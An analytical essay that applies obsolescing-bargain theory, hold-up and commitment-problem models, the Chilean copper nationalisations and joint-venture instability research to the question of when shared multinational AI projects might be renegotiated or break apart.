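# Obsolescing bargains and joint-venture instability as models for shared AI projects

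## Why partners reopen a deal: sunk investments, outside options and commitment

In an obsolescing bargain, a host government reopens the terms of its deal with a foreign investor once the investor has sunk its money and can no longer threaten to stay away. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and scholars of international business used it to explain the expropriations of the 1970s, when governments of developing countries took over foreign-owned mines and oil fields. A second body of research deals with international joint ventures, which are jointly owned by parent firms from different countries. Such a venture often ends, or one parent takes it over, sooner than the other parent had planned. *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (Inkpen and Beamish, 1997) attributes this to shifts in bargaining power.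 Once one partner has acquired the other's knowledge, it no longer needs the other, and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

The two literatures describe much the same pattern. Two parties make a deal when each needs the other, then one comes to need the other less and asks for more or leaves. A shared AI project, in which several states or firms jointly pay for, build or control advanced AI, could follow the same pattern. Its members would pool money, researchers and compute (the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and time on them). They would jointly own the resulting model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A government might join because it cannot assemble enough compute or talent alone, then find some years later that it can. It might then ask its partners for better terms, or leave.

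### Sunk money and hold-up

A sunk investment is spending that the investor cannot recover if it leaves. Suppose a company can build a mine that costs $80 million to build and $20 million to run, and brings in $130 million over its life. The government promises to take no more than $10 million in tax, so the company expects a profit of $20 million and builds the mine.

Once the mine exists, the $80 million is gone whether the company stays or not. The company now compares only future revenue with the cost of running the mine, and it will keep digging at any tax below $110 million. If the government raises the tax to $60 million, the company gets back $50 million of the $80 million it spent, a loss of $30 million, but closing the mine would lose all $80 million. The government can demand more even though nobody has learned anything new about the ore or the price of metal, because its terms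 now need only be good enough to keep the company, not to attract it.

Economists call it hold-up when one partner demands better terms because the other's investment is already sunk. It hurts the host as well, because a company that expects the tax will not build, and some mines that would have benefited both sides never open. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, by Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, derives the obsolescing bargain from this problem and examines one solution, a bilateral investment treaty that restricts the host's ability to alter agreed terms. Such treaties may also harm host countries. In the paper's analysis, a few poor countries can tip all the others into signing, which leaves them all worse off.

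A specific investment is an asset worth much more inside one partnership than outside it. Specific and sunk investments overlap, but they are not the same. A data centre full of standard chips could serve other users, while software written around one partner's private chip design has few other uses. A firm that owns such software is exposed to that partner even if it could recover some of its money. When both partners have made specific investments, each can hold up the other.

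Sunk money does not always weaken the investor. Eden, Lenway and Schuler report in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that Vernon's account fared much worse when researchers applied it to factories than to mines and oil. Manufacturers tend to invest smaller sums that they can move more easily, their know-how is harder to copy, and they can keep the host interested by continuing to bring in new technology. Bennett and Sharpe's 1979 study of the Mexican car industry found the reverse of an obsolescing bargain. Mexico's government was strongest before the foreign car makers arrived, because they wanted access to its market. Their bargaining power rose once they had built ties with local suppliers and customers. One therefore has to ask what each side could get elsewhere as well as how much a partner has sunk.

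### Dividing a joint value of 100

What a partner could get by leaving, and acting alone or with others, is its outside option. The usual model of bargaining starts from there. Call the value of the joint undertaking *V* and the outside options of the two partners *a* and *b*. Neither will accept less than its option, so what remains to divide is the surplus, *V* − *a* − *b*. If they share the surplus equally, the first partner receives

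*a* + (*V* − *a* − *b*) / 2

and the second receives *b* plus the same half.

If a venture has a joint value of 100 and each of its two partners has an outside option of 20, the surplus is 60. Splitting it equally gives each partner 20 + 30 = 50. If the first partner's option then rises to 50 and nothing else changes, the surplus falls to 30 and the split becomes 65 to 35. The first partner gets 15 more because it could do better on its own, even though it contributes nothing extra and the venture's output is unchanged. If its option rises to 85, the two options add up to 105. The first partner will not stay for less than 85, which leaves at most 15 for a partner that can get 20 elsewhere, so no split keeps both in the venture.

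The equal division of the surplus is a version of a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. To explain why real negotiators might arrive at it, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled two parties who take turns making offers. In one version the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks may collapse at any moment. In both, the outcome approaches Nash's as the pressure to settle becomes very small. If the talks may collapse, each side's fallback in Nash's formula is what it would have after the collapse. But if only impatience drives the parties, the fallback is what each side earns during the talks, which may have little to do with its prospects outside.

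The main objection to the model is that strategic bargainers should ignore an outside option that its holder would not take up. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) pointed this out in *An outside option experiment*, noting that economists often put outside options straight into Nash's formula. If the objection is right, an option of 50 changes nothing for a partner that already receives 50, since it gains nothing by leaving. A partner with an option of 65 would receive 65, just enough to keep it, whereas the equal-surplus formula would give it 72.5. Their experiment indicated that this prediction did well against the conventional one.

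The disagreement affects when new terms should appear. Under the equal-surplus rule, every improvement in a partner's outside option should raise its share. Under the rival rule, the terms can stay the same for years while that option improves, then change once it is worth more than what the partner already receives. A long period without new terms is therefore weak evidence that power has not shifted. Under both rules, the venture fails when the partners' outside options together exceed the joint value.

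### New terms or a break

Inkpen and Beamish define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them finds unplanned and premature. This can include a shift of control as well as the end of the venture, so a theory that explains instability in this sense may not explain which of the two will happen. *Structural Stability and Reconfiguration of International Joint Ventures* (1998) objects that viewing joint ventures as inherently fragile cannot account for the many that stay stable for a long time, and looks for stabilising forces as well as destabilising ones.

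In the model, when one partner's outside option rises from 20 to 50, the partners are worth 100 together and 70 apart, so both can gain from staying. That partner's increased power explains why the split moves to 65 and 35. It does not explain why the partners would separate and lose 30, so a breakup at this point needs a further explanation. When the option reaches 85, the partners are worth 105 apart, so ending the venture destroys no value and needs no special explanation.

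Political scientists have studied this puzzle mostly in connection with war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that because fighting is costly for everyone, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. In his example, two players divide $100. Each can refuse to bargain and fight, at a cost of $20, for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. Fearon therefore rejected the common argument that a shift in the balance of power is enough by itself to make war rational. A rising state and a declining one should still be able to agree on terms, so the analyst has to explain what prevents them from doing so.

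The comparison with business has limits, because firms can enforce their agreements in court, while states have no authority above them to enforce theirs. But a host government can rewrite the law under which an investor operates, and a treaty among governments depends heavily on their continued consent. A project run by states is closer to Fearon's setting than a venture between two companies under one commercial code is.

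Fearon considered three reasons why a deal that benefits both sides might fail, and all three apply to joint undertakings. One is private information. If each of the two players is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. They could share what they know, but neither has reason to be candid, because under the equal-surplus formula a partner gains half a point in the split for every point it adds to the apparent value of its outside option. Sometimes a party cannot prove its strength even if it wants to. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view without revealing its plans. A member of an AI project might face a similar problem if it could show how good its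 unreleased system is only by revealing how it works.

Private information should matter less as partners get to know each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that it explains prolonged conflicts poorly, since both sides have had years to learn about each other, and that it gives a strange account of 1939. As Powell reads the record, Britain became readier to fight as it grew more certain that it could not accept what Hitler wanted, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him. Private information is a similarly doubtful explanation when a joint venture breaks up after twenty years of shared accounts and engineers.

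Another possible cause is that the thing in dispute cannot be divided. A venture has one chief executive, and an AI project may have to decide which member keeps the weights. Fearon found this cause logically sound but less convincing than the others, since the loser can usually take money or a concession on another matter, or the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that if two sides would otherwise fight over an indivisible prize, both should prefer a lottery with the same odds, because it gives each the same chance of winning without the damage of a fight. The obstacle is the suspicion that the loser will not accept the draw. On Powell's argument, then, indivisible control is a case of the remaining cause, which is that one side cannot be held to its promise.

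### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after becoming stronger. A two-year venture is enough to show how this works.

The venture yields 100 a year for two years. One partner is losing strength. If it leaves now, it can secure 140 over the two years and its rival can secure 20, so staying together is worth 40 more in total. But the rival is growing, and the weakening partner knows that by next year the rival will be able to take 80 of that year's 100, leaving it only 20. To match the 140 it can get by leaving, the weakening partner would need 120 this year. Even if the rival hands over everything the venture yields this year, that is only 100, so the weakening partner leaves and the two together lose 40.

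Both partners would prefer some other divisions. For example, the weakening partner could take all 100 this year and 50 next year, for a total of 150, leaving the rival 50 instead of 20. The rival has good reason to promise this today, but next year it will be able to secure 80 and will have no reason to settle for 50. Both partners can see this now, and neither is hiding anything or has misjudged the other.

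Powell gives the general condition. Let *B* be the value of everything still to be divided, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and the weakening partner can each secure alone, counting from a given date. The discount factor *δ* is the weight the partners put on next year's money compared with this year's. Bargaining breaks down if

*δM*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

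The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus from staying together. In the example, with no discounting, the venture breaks because the shift is 80 − 20 = 60, which is larger than the surplus of 200 − (20 + 140) = 40.

Speed therefore matters as well as size. Suppose the rival will be able to secure only 55 next year. The weakening partner can then count on 45 next year and needs 95 now, which is within the 100 the venture has to give. The shift of 35 is smaller than the surplus of 40, so the partners stay together on changing terms. The example also assumes that the rival has no money besides the venture's income. If it could borrow a little over 20 from a bank and pay it to its partner at the start, both would be better off than if they parted. This qualification is serious for rich firms and states, but less so where the weaker partner wants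 something that money does not readily buy, such as a secure place in a field its rival is about to dominate.

A partner whose outside option rises to 85 in a venture worth 100 leaves because it can do better alone, whereas in the commitment problem the weakening partner leaves, while it still has something to take with it. Fearon similarly argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked. When a real project ends, which partner left is therefore a clue to the cause, though a partner that leaves in a strong position may also have misread the other's strength.

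The historical evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but not conclusive. Fearon cites German fears of Russia's growing army before 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would have made it keep that promise once it was stronger. Still, he thinks it hard to argue that this logic alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He suspects that it made them more willing to run a risk of war that also had other causes, including private information.

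Sometimes the thing that partners bargain over is itself a source of power. Fearon's example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a concession today weakens the side that makes it in every later negotiation. Powell, building on a later model of Fearon's, argues that such bargaining need not end in a fight. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the stronger side can keep asking for a little more and the weaker side can keep agreeing. War can result when a single concession causes a large jump in power. In Powell's version of the model, if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, war is certain only if the jump in one side's chance of winning is at least 25 percentage points. In a shared AI project, skills pass between partners gradually as people work together, but a member that hands over a full copy of the model weights may lose most of its leverage in a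 day.

The discussion so far treats each partner as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption too. A faction in power may choose a fight that badly harms its country if winning improves the faction's chance of staying in office, and its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it for forgoing the fight. A minister who gains votes by seizing a foreign mine is in much the same position. A project between governments may therefore break down even if it would produce a surplus, because the people who decide may not be the ones who receive it.

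### When growth should threaten a project

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two main mechanisms, private information and commitment problems, to AI. It argues that both, especially commitment problems, add to the risk of war between states competing over the technology. The essay is about rivals, however. For partners, the first question is whether their growth makes them more valuable to each other or just better able to do without each other.

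The model makes a testable prediction that members' growth threatens a project when their combined outside options grow more than the joint value in absolute terms, not percentages. In the earlier example, the joint value is 100 and the two outside options are 20 each. If both options double while the joint value grows by half, the surplus rises from 60 to 70, making the project safer. If the same rates continue, the surplus falls to 65 in the second round and 17.5 in the third, and in the fourth the options total 640 against a joint value of about 506. A project can thus look healthy for some time under growth rates that will eventually end it. The commitment problem could end it sooner if one member's strength jumps by more than the surplus in a single round.

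A member's growth has a different effect when it also raises the project's value. If a member's new laboratory adds 30 to its outside option and 30 to the joint value, the surplus does not change. The member can claim a larger share without reducing the amount its partner receives. The partners would probably negotiate hard but stay together.

These explanations are hard to test because outside options rarely appear in anyone's accounts. If we infer that a partner had a better option because it left, or lacked one because it stayed, the theory can never be proved wrong. A fair test needs evidence from before the outcome about what the partner had built, which other partners were available to it, and what it would have had to give up by leaving.

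## Copper mining in Chile: how a host government's bargaining power grew

Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, dominated Chile's copper industry. Anaconda's main mine was Chuquicamata, the world's largest open-pit copper mine, and Kennecott owned El Teniente, the largest underground one. Chile nationalised both mines in 1971. Tax laws, company accounts and investment plans from the years before nationalisation show what the government and the companies could each do without the other.

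### A growing share of the profits

The Chilean government took 16% of the copper companies' pre-tax profits in 1930, 28% in 1940, 58% in 1950 and 69% in 1955. The political scientist Theodore Moran, in *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*, cited these figures from Vernon as evidence that governments gained bargaining power as local ability grew. The share then barely moved and was again 69% in 1964.

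The companies could still get better terms when Chile wanted something new from them. Edwards (2025), in *Expropriation Without Compensation*, describes a 1955 law that replaced a flat 65% tax on profits with a sliding scale. A company paid 75% if its output stayed below a threshold, but only 50% if it doubled its output. The companies had already sunk their money into the existing mines, but the government had to attract new investment to get larger ones.

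Anaconda was willing to expand on these terms and Kennecott was not. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, recounts that Kennecott's officials told the Chilean Congress plainly that they planned no substantial investment. An unsigned blog history, *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), largely agrees with Moran and Edwards where their figures overlap. It puts investment between 1945 and 1965 at $347 million for Anaconda and $53 million for Kennecott. By the mid-1960s Chile supplied 67% of Anaconda's earnings but only 13% of Kennecott's, because Kennecott had large, cheap reserves in the United States. Those reserves gave Kennecott the better outside option, but its reluctance to invest made Chileans more determined to take over El Teniente as soon as they had the skills to run it.

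### Why the original bargain decays

Vernon's explanation starts before the company arrives, when nobody knows whether a deposit will be profitable. The company has the money and skill to find out and can take both to another country, so the government offers generous terms. If exploring a deposit costs $20 million and only one in four is worth mining, a company that explores four must earn $80 million from the successful one just to recover its exploration costs.

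Once the company has built the mine, its capital is sunk and the uncertainty that justified the generous terms is gone. The government sees $80 million earned on a $20 million search, but may not see the three failed searches, which could have been in other countries. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, add that the deal looks even worse to the government if the investment is highly profitable and the company sends large sums home. Meanwhile, local people learn the business and the country needs the company less. The government then makes new demands, which can range from higher taxes to full ownership.

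Once a company has sunk capital into a mine, the government can claim better terms, but it has little to gain by expelling the company if it cannot run the mine itself. Local learning improves the government's alternative to a deal, because a government that can run the mine nearly as well as the company does would lose little by taking over.

Chile had learned a good deal by 1971. Moran reports that its mines produced about 712,000 tonnes of copper that year, 13% more than in the companies' best year. But the companies had planned to reach 1,054,000 tonnes, and costs per tonne reportedly rose substantially after they left.

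Skill in production gives a host country less bargaining power if the foreign company controls a later stage that others find hard to enter. In Moran's account, the United Fruit Company could sell plantations in Central America and keep its hold on the banana trade because it still controlled shipping and distribution. In aluminium, the obstacle for newcomers was the cost of refineries and smelters. In copper and oil, the obstacle was production itself, which gave countries such as Chile a strong position. But Moran warned that a government that pushed its customers too hard might drive them to develop other sources and buy from it only when supplies were short.

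### How Kennecott involved its lenders and customers

By the late 1950s El Teniente needed a large investment to keep its output from falling. Kennecott wanted to expand the mine without risking more of its own money. Eduardo Frei, who became president in 1964, gave it that chance by proposing that the state buy stakes in the mines, a policy he called Chileanisation.

Kennecott surprised Frei's negotiators by offering to sell 51% of El Teniente. The state bought the stake in 1967 for $80 million, which Kennecott then lent to the new joint company to expand the mine. Kennecott also continued to manage the mine. Before the sale, the two sides agreed to raise the mine's book value, its value in the company's accounts, from about $72 million to $285 million. According to the blog history, Chile also cut the tax rate from over 80% to 44%. Kennecott now owned 49% of a mine that was about to grow,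 and it had brought no new money into the country.

Kennecott also made sure that others would lose if Chile seized the mine. The Chilean state guaranteed Kennecott's loan under New York law, and a United States government agency insured it against expropriation. The Export-Import Bank, another United States government agency, lent the venture $110 million. Kennecott raised another $45 million by signing long-term sales contracts with customers in Europe and Asia and selling banks the right to collect the payments. A European group led by an Italian bank bought $30 million of these rights, and a Japanese group led by Mitsui bought $15 million. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean operations, said the aim was that "nobody expropriates Kennecott without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

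Anaconda refused to sell in 1967 and promised to raise production. It paid for a $150 million expansion itself, and the journalist Norman Gall wrote that nationalisation caught it "virtually defenseless". The price of copper rose from 31 to 47.5 cents a pound between 1964 and 1969, and the Chilean left argued that the country would have kept the whole gain if it had owned the mines outright. In 1969 Anaconda agreed to sell 51% of its two main mines and a quarter of a third for their book value of $197 million, which the state paid in bonds. A new rule also gave Chile 91% of any revenue above a set copper price.

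### Nationalisation and compensation

These terms lasted less than two years. Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 after promising to nationalise the mines, and in July 1971 Congress unanimously amended the constitution to do so. The amendment cancelled the contracts of the 1960s. It set compensation at book value minus several deductions, and let the president also subtract "excessive profits" going back to 1955. Allende defined these as profits above 12% of book value a year. By this calculation, Anaconda and Kennecott would receive nothing for their three largest mines and would owe Chile about $388 million.

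Kennecott protested that its supposed excess profits, $410 million, were larger than the $253 million it had received from El Teniente in the whole period. Edwards traces part of the problem to the new book value of 1967. Officials divided profits earned after that date by the old, much lower value, so Kennecott's annual profit rate jumped from 33% to more than 100%. He also argues that the government ignored the risk of expropriation. An investor that can earn 10% safely at home needs about 15.8% in a country where it has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing half its investment. Part of the seemingly excessive profit was therefore compensation for the risk of expropriation, which Chile then carried out.

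The record of compensation is less clear-cut than scholars often suggest when they use the case to show that Kennecott's strategy worked. Eden and colleagues, citing Moran, write that Kennecott received nearly full compensation and Anaconda none. Moran put Kennecott's compensation at $93 million or more, but this was the guaranteed $80 million loan plus interest, and he wrote before the final settlements. In 1974 the military government that had overthrown Allende agreed to pay Anaconda $253 million of the $325 million it claimed, and Kennecott $68 million of its $276 million. The generals wanted good relations with the United States, so these sums are weak evidence about either company's earlier strategy. Kennecott did well to recover its loan and to earn about $115 million in profit between 1964 and 1970 on a business with an initial net worth of $69 million, but its allies abroad did not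 stop it from losing the mine.

Moran argues that Kennecott misjudged Chilean politics. It had expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, whom some extra foreign pressure might have influenced. By 1970 even those parties had joined the movement for nationalisation. A president who had promised voters nationalisation was ready to go ahead even if foreign pressure made it more expensive.

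Bargaining power alone does not explain why Chile took the mines instead of asking for another increase in its share. If the companies' production plans were realistic, the mines would have produced nearly 50% more copper under their management, so there was still something to gain from continuing the partnership. But politicians had competed for years over who could get more from the companies, and a new government could have overturned any new contract after the next election.

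### A contract that enforces itself

A company that foresees such treatment can plan for it. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, modelled a long-term contract between a foreign company and a host government that no court can hold to its word. Each year the company chooses an investment *I*, which produces output *R*(*I*). The host then either accepts the payment *t* that the contract gives it or seizes all the output. If it seizes, the company never invests there again. The host therefore honours the contract only as long as

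*t* + *δW* ≥ *R*(*I*).

Here *W* is the value, as of next year, of everything the host can still expect from the contract, and *δ* is again the weight the host puts on next year's money. The company will leave unless it also expects to gain from staying.

A bigger investment produces more output, which gives the host more reason to seize the project. The company therefore starts small and promises to pay the host later. As the payments come closer, the host has more to lose by breaking the contract, so the company can safely invest more. A host that is as patient as the company and indifferent to risk does not mind waiting if the later payments are large enough. In the contract that is best for the company, such a host receives nothing until investment is about to peak. The company's expected returns fall over time because it owes the host a growing share of the project's future output.

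In Thomas and Worrall's numerical example, an investment of *I* in a given year produces either nothing or 4√*I*, with equal probability. Profit is highest when the company invests 1, which produces 2 on average. For *δ* = 7/8, their formulas give the following path. The last two columns show the expected value of all future income to each side.

| Good years so far | Investment | Value to host | Value to company |
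|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.32 | 5.43 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.98 | 4.97 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.56 | 4.44 |

Nothing changes after a bad year, because there is no output to seize. If the host is less patient, with *δ* below two-thirds, investment never reaches 1.

The host's share grows in this model even though nobody breaks a promise, learns a new skill or sinks money for more than a year. Rising taxes therefore do not prove hold-up, since the two sides may have planned them from the start. The basic model fits a factory that needs new investment every year better than a mine that needs most of its investment at the start. But some resource companies have found ways to invest in stages. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages, and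 an executive said the company wanted to be sure the incentives were still there.

Thomas and Worrall assume that the host cannot run the project alone. *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp 2008) drops this assumption and lets the host earn a fraction *λ* of the company's profit by itself. Suppose an investment of 20 a year yields output of 30, and the host's discount factor *δ* is 0.9. The company can offer at most its whole profit of 10 a year, which is worth 100 to the host. If the host seizes one year's output and then produces alone, it gets 30 + 90*λ*. This exceeds 100 if the host can earn more than about 78% of the company's profit by itself, and then no promise will stop it from seizing at this level of investment.

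The company can respond by investing less, which leaves less to seize. In Opp's model, the host's income rises at first as its own ability improves, because it can demand a larger share, and then falls as the company cuts its investment. Eventually the company does not invest at all. Similarly, if one member of a shared AI project is close to matching the project on its own, its partners might hold back their best researchers or newest methods well before anyone leaves.

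Opp cites Bolivia as a host that had not reached this point. Its government announced that it would expropriate the gas industry but gave up the plan in 2006 because it lacked local expertise.

### How often governments took over foreign firms

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin compiled the main record of expropriations in this period. By his count, which Thomas and Worrall report, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. These firms held 4.4% of the book value of all foreign-owned firms in those countries. The count includes forced sales and renegotiations as well as outright seizures. Because a large oil company and a tea estate are hardly comparable, Kobrin also counted all the takeovers in one industry, country and year as a single act. He recorded 563 such acts between 1960 and 1979.

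The takeovers were concentrated among a few regimes. Of more than 300 political regimes in 79 developing countries, 28 expropriated foreign investors on a massive scale. Foreign companies had also sunk money under many of the others, so sunk money alone does not explain a seizure. Michael Minor, who continued the count to 1992, found that expropriation had become rare. These counts cover transfers of ownership but not ordinary tax rises, so they capture broken agreements much better than changed terms. Tax rises can be steep even in rich countries. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

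*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied oil nationalisations worldwide between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. This held within individual countries over time, so fixed differences between countries can't explain it. The price effect fits Thomas and Worrall's condition, because if people expect a high price to fall again, it increases what a government can seize today by more than it increases the value of future payments.

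### Factories, politics and treaties

In a 1987 study of manufacturing, Kobrin found evidence that bargains did not obsolesce as Vernon's theory predicts, particularly in high-technology industries, where the company can keep offering the host something newer. He measured a foreign parent's bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary it owned. Kobrin's record of expropriations is consistent with this finding. Opp notes that mines and utilities in that record faced a higher risk than manufacturers.

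Ownership is an imperfect measure, because a government can raise a company's taxes without taking its shares. Thomas and Worrall also argue that manufacturers' hosts receive a growing share over time in their model, so any opposing force must be strong. Changing technology may be one such force, and assets that age too quickly to be worth seizing may be another. Vachani's study of foreign subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985 supports the role of technology, since companies with more advanced technology were better at protecting their bargains over the long run.

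Eden and colleagues criticise the model more broadly, arguing that companies and governments now seldom negotiate formal terms of entry and instead bargain repeatedly over many policies that affect a whole industry. The two sides may also share some goals, such as an internationally competitive industry. In their political bargaining model, Eden and colleagues therefore keep Vernon's focus on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but they do not assume that power moves towards the host. Their model fits more cases but is harder to refute, because some combination of these factors can explain almost any outcome.

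Eden and Molot add a second group of investors to the approach. In Canada, American car makers had been established for decades when Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built plants there in the 1980s. The government could then bargain with either group, and the older companies had to defend their position against both the newcomers and the state. A new investor can thus improve a host's outside option even if the host has learned nothing.

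Legal protection may also stop a bargain from obsolescing. In the 1960s American companies relied mainly on their own government for this. The Hickenlooper Amendment required the president to suspend aid to countries that expropriated American property and failed to meet their legal obligations within six months. The United States formally applied it only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka took over foreign companies' oil distribution facilities. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the rest, since it had already lost the aid and had nothing more to fear.

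Investment treaties give companies a different remedy by letting them take a government to international arbitration themselves. Sauvant and Wells argue in *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* (2021) that such treaties make it much harder for governments to reopen contracts, so governments must get the terms right at the start. The treaties may protect investors, but they do not stop the host's bargaining power from growing. A government that comes to see a contract as unfair but cannot adjust it may have to either endure it or break it.

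Governments have also become more welcoming. Wint (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced*, cites United Nations figures showing that 95% of changes to countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made them more open to foreign investors. But he asks whether friction might persist in some sectors, and recent events in mining suggest that it has.

Mali adopted a mining code in 2023 that increased the state's share, then pressed for more from Barrick, a Canadian company that owned 80% of the country's largest gold mining complex. The government blocked gold exports, Barrick suspended mining in January 2025, and in June a Malian court put the mine under a temporary administrator. In November Barrick announced a settlement under which it regained control and dropped its arbitration claim. Niger went further, announcing in June 2025 that it would nationalise Somaïr, a uranium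 mine in which the French company Orano held about 63%. Both countries had military governments and both companies had invested long before, so these conditions cannot explain why one dispute ended in a settlement and the other in a takeover.

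## How often international joint ventures end, and what the figures mean

Kobrin counted how often foreign firms lost their property to a host state. Since at least 1971, researchers have tried to measure how often one partner in a joint venture leaves, sells or closes the business. *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* (Hennart, Kim and Zeng, 1998) reports that well-known studies put the share of international joint ventures that eventually break up at between one-third and two-thirds. *Innocents Abroad* (2014) gives a range of 30 to 70%, citing Franko, Harrigan and Kogut among others.

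These figures are hard to compare because the studies cover different places and count different things. The management scholar Bruce Kogut followed manufacturing ventures in the United States and described his work for executives in *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, published in Chief Executive. *Foreign Entry and Survival* (Li, 1995) covers two American high-technology industries, and *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures* (Konara, Stone and Mohr) covers China. *Joint Venture Performance Revisited* (2004) has the largest count and covers Japanese firms' subsidiaries worldwide.

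| Study | Sample | Ending counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut | 92 manufacturing joint ventures in the United States | Purchase by a partner or outsider, or closure | Purchases and closures had different causes |
| Li | Foreign subsidiaries in the US computer and drug industries, 1974–89 | Exit | More exits among joint ventures and acquired firms than among subsidiaries built from scratch |
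| Hennart and colleagues | 355 Japanese stakes in US manufacturing affiliates | Sale or liquidation of the stake | More sales of joint-venture stakes, but no more liquidations |
| *Joint Venture Performance Revisited* | 27,974 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese firms | Exit | Similar rates for joint ventures and wholly owned subsidiaries |
| Konara and colleagues | 459 joint ventures in China founded 1985–2010, followed to the end of 2014 | Foreign partner buys out the venture or sells its stake | 110 ended in one of these ways (24%) |

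### What counts as an ending

Suppose a researcher follows 100 joint ventures for ten years. In 50 of them ownership never changes, and in 15 the partners alter their shares but both stay. In 20 one partner buys out the other, in 5 the partners sell to a third party, and in the last 10 they liquidate the venture. The instability rate is 50% if any change of ownership counts, 35% if only the end of shared ownership counts, 20% if only buyouts by a partner count, and 10% if only liquidations count. If the partners had planned 12 of the 50 changes from the start, the rate of unplanned change is 38%.

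Inkpen and Beamish count only unplanned changes. To do the same, a researcher has to know what the partners originally intended, which a register of owners does not show. Makino, Chan and colleagues (2007) make a similar distinction in *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures*. They call an ending intended if the venture has achieved the purposes for which the partners formed it, and unintended if unforeseen events in the outside world, inside the venture or between the partners stop it from continuing. They found that how long a venture lasts varies with its original purpose, the conditions at the start and the kind of unforeseen event it meets.

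Even a simple count of ended ventures combines opposite decisions. A foreign firm that buys out its local partner is committing itself further to the country, while one that sells its stake is withdrawing. Konara and colleagues examined buyouts and sales separately and found that changes in political and economic risk, and the number of partners, affected buyouts more strongly. Pooling them would have averaged effects of different sizes, and if a factor encouraged one and discouraged the other, its effects could cancel out.

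Yan and Zeng (1999), in *International Joint Venture Instability*, criticised the field for using unclear concepts and inconsistent measures, and for studying how ventures ended while neglecting how they developed. They proposed treating instability as a neutral process instead of a sign of trouble. Cheng (2013), in a thesis also called *International Joint Venture Instability*, adds that a factor that increases a venture's instability does not always reduce its stability. Research on why ventures break up may therefore reveal little about what would keep one together.

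Counts of endings also miss the ventures in which partners agreed on new terms. Reuer and Ariño (2000), in *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, asked Spanish firms in 80 alliances whether the partners had renegotiated the contract. Renegotiation was more likely when the firm had made specific investments in the alliance. Hold-up would produce this result, but a simpler explanation is that firms take more trouble to correct a bad contract when they have a lot at stake. Cross-border alliances were no more likely to be renegotiated than domestic ones, though a sample of 80 could easily miss a modest difference.

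New terms may also be a step towards the end of a venture. *The Trap of Continual Ownership Change in International Equity Joint Ventures* proposes that partners who are disappointed with early results sometimes rearrange their ownership repeatedly, which locks the venture into bad choices and sends it into decline. If so, a researcher who counts the first rearrangement as a successful adaptation and stops tracking the venture there will misjudge the outcome.

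### The yearly hazard

The share of ventures that ended means little without knowing how long the researcher watched them. So researchers use the hazard, the share of ventures still running at the start of a year that end during it. If 8% of the surviving ventures end each year, 34% will have ended after five years, 57% after ten and 66% after thirteen. Ventures with the same yearly risk could therefore produce the whole published range, from one-third to two-thirds.

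Ventures still running when a study stops also complicate the figures, because nobody knows how long they will last. Suppose that 10 of 100 ventures end in their first year, and another 40 are only one year old when the study stops. Of the remaining 50, 10 end in their second year. Dividing the 20 endings by 100 ventures gives 20%, but this treats the 40 young ventures as if they had survived a second year. Survival analysis counts ventures only while they can be observed, so the hazard (the share of those ventures that end in a given year) is 10% in the first year and 10 out of 50, or 20%, in the second. The chance of surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so 28% end within two years.

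Kogut found the number of ventures at risk in the third year by starting with all 92 and subtracting those that had already ended and those still running but not yet three years old. The ventures' ages also affect the 24% in China. Konara and colleagues could observe a venture founded in 1985 for up to 29 years, but one founded in 2010 for only about four, so 24% is not a lifetime rate. It also doesn't count all endings, because their sample contains only ventures that survived or that the foreign partner bought or sold.

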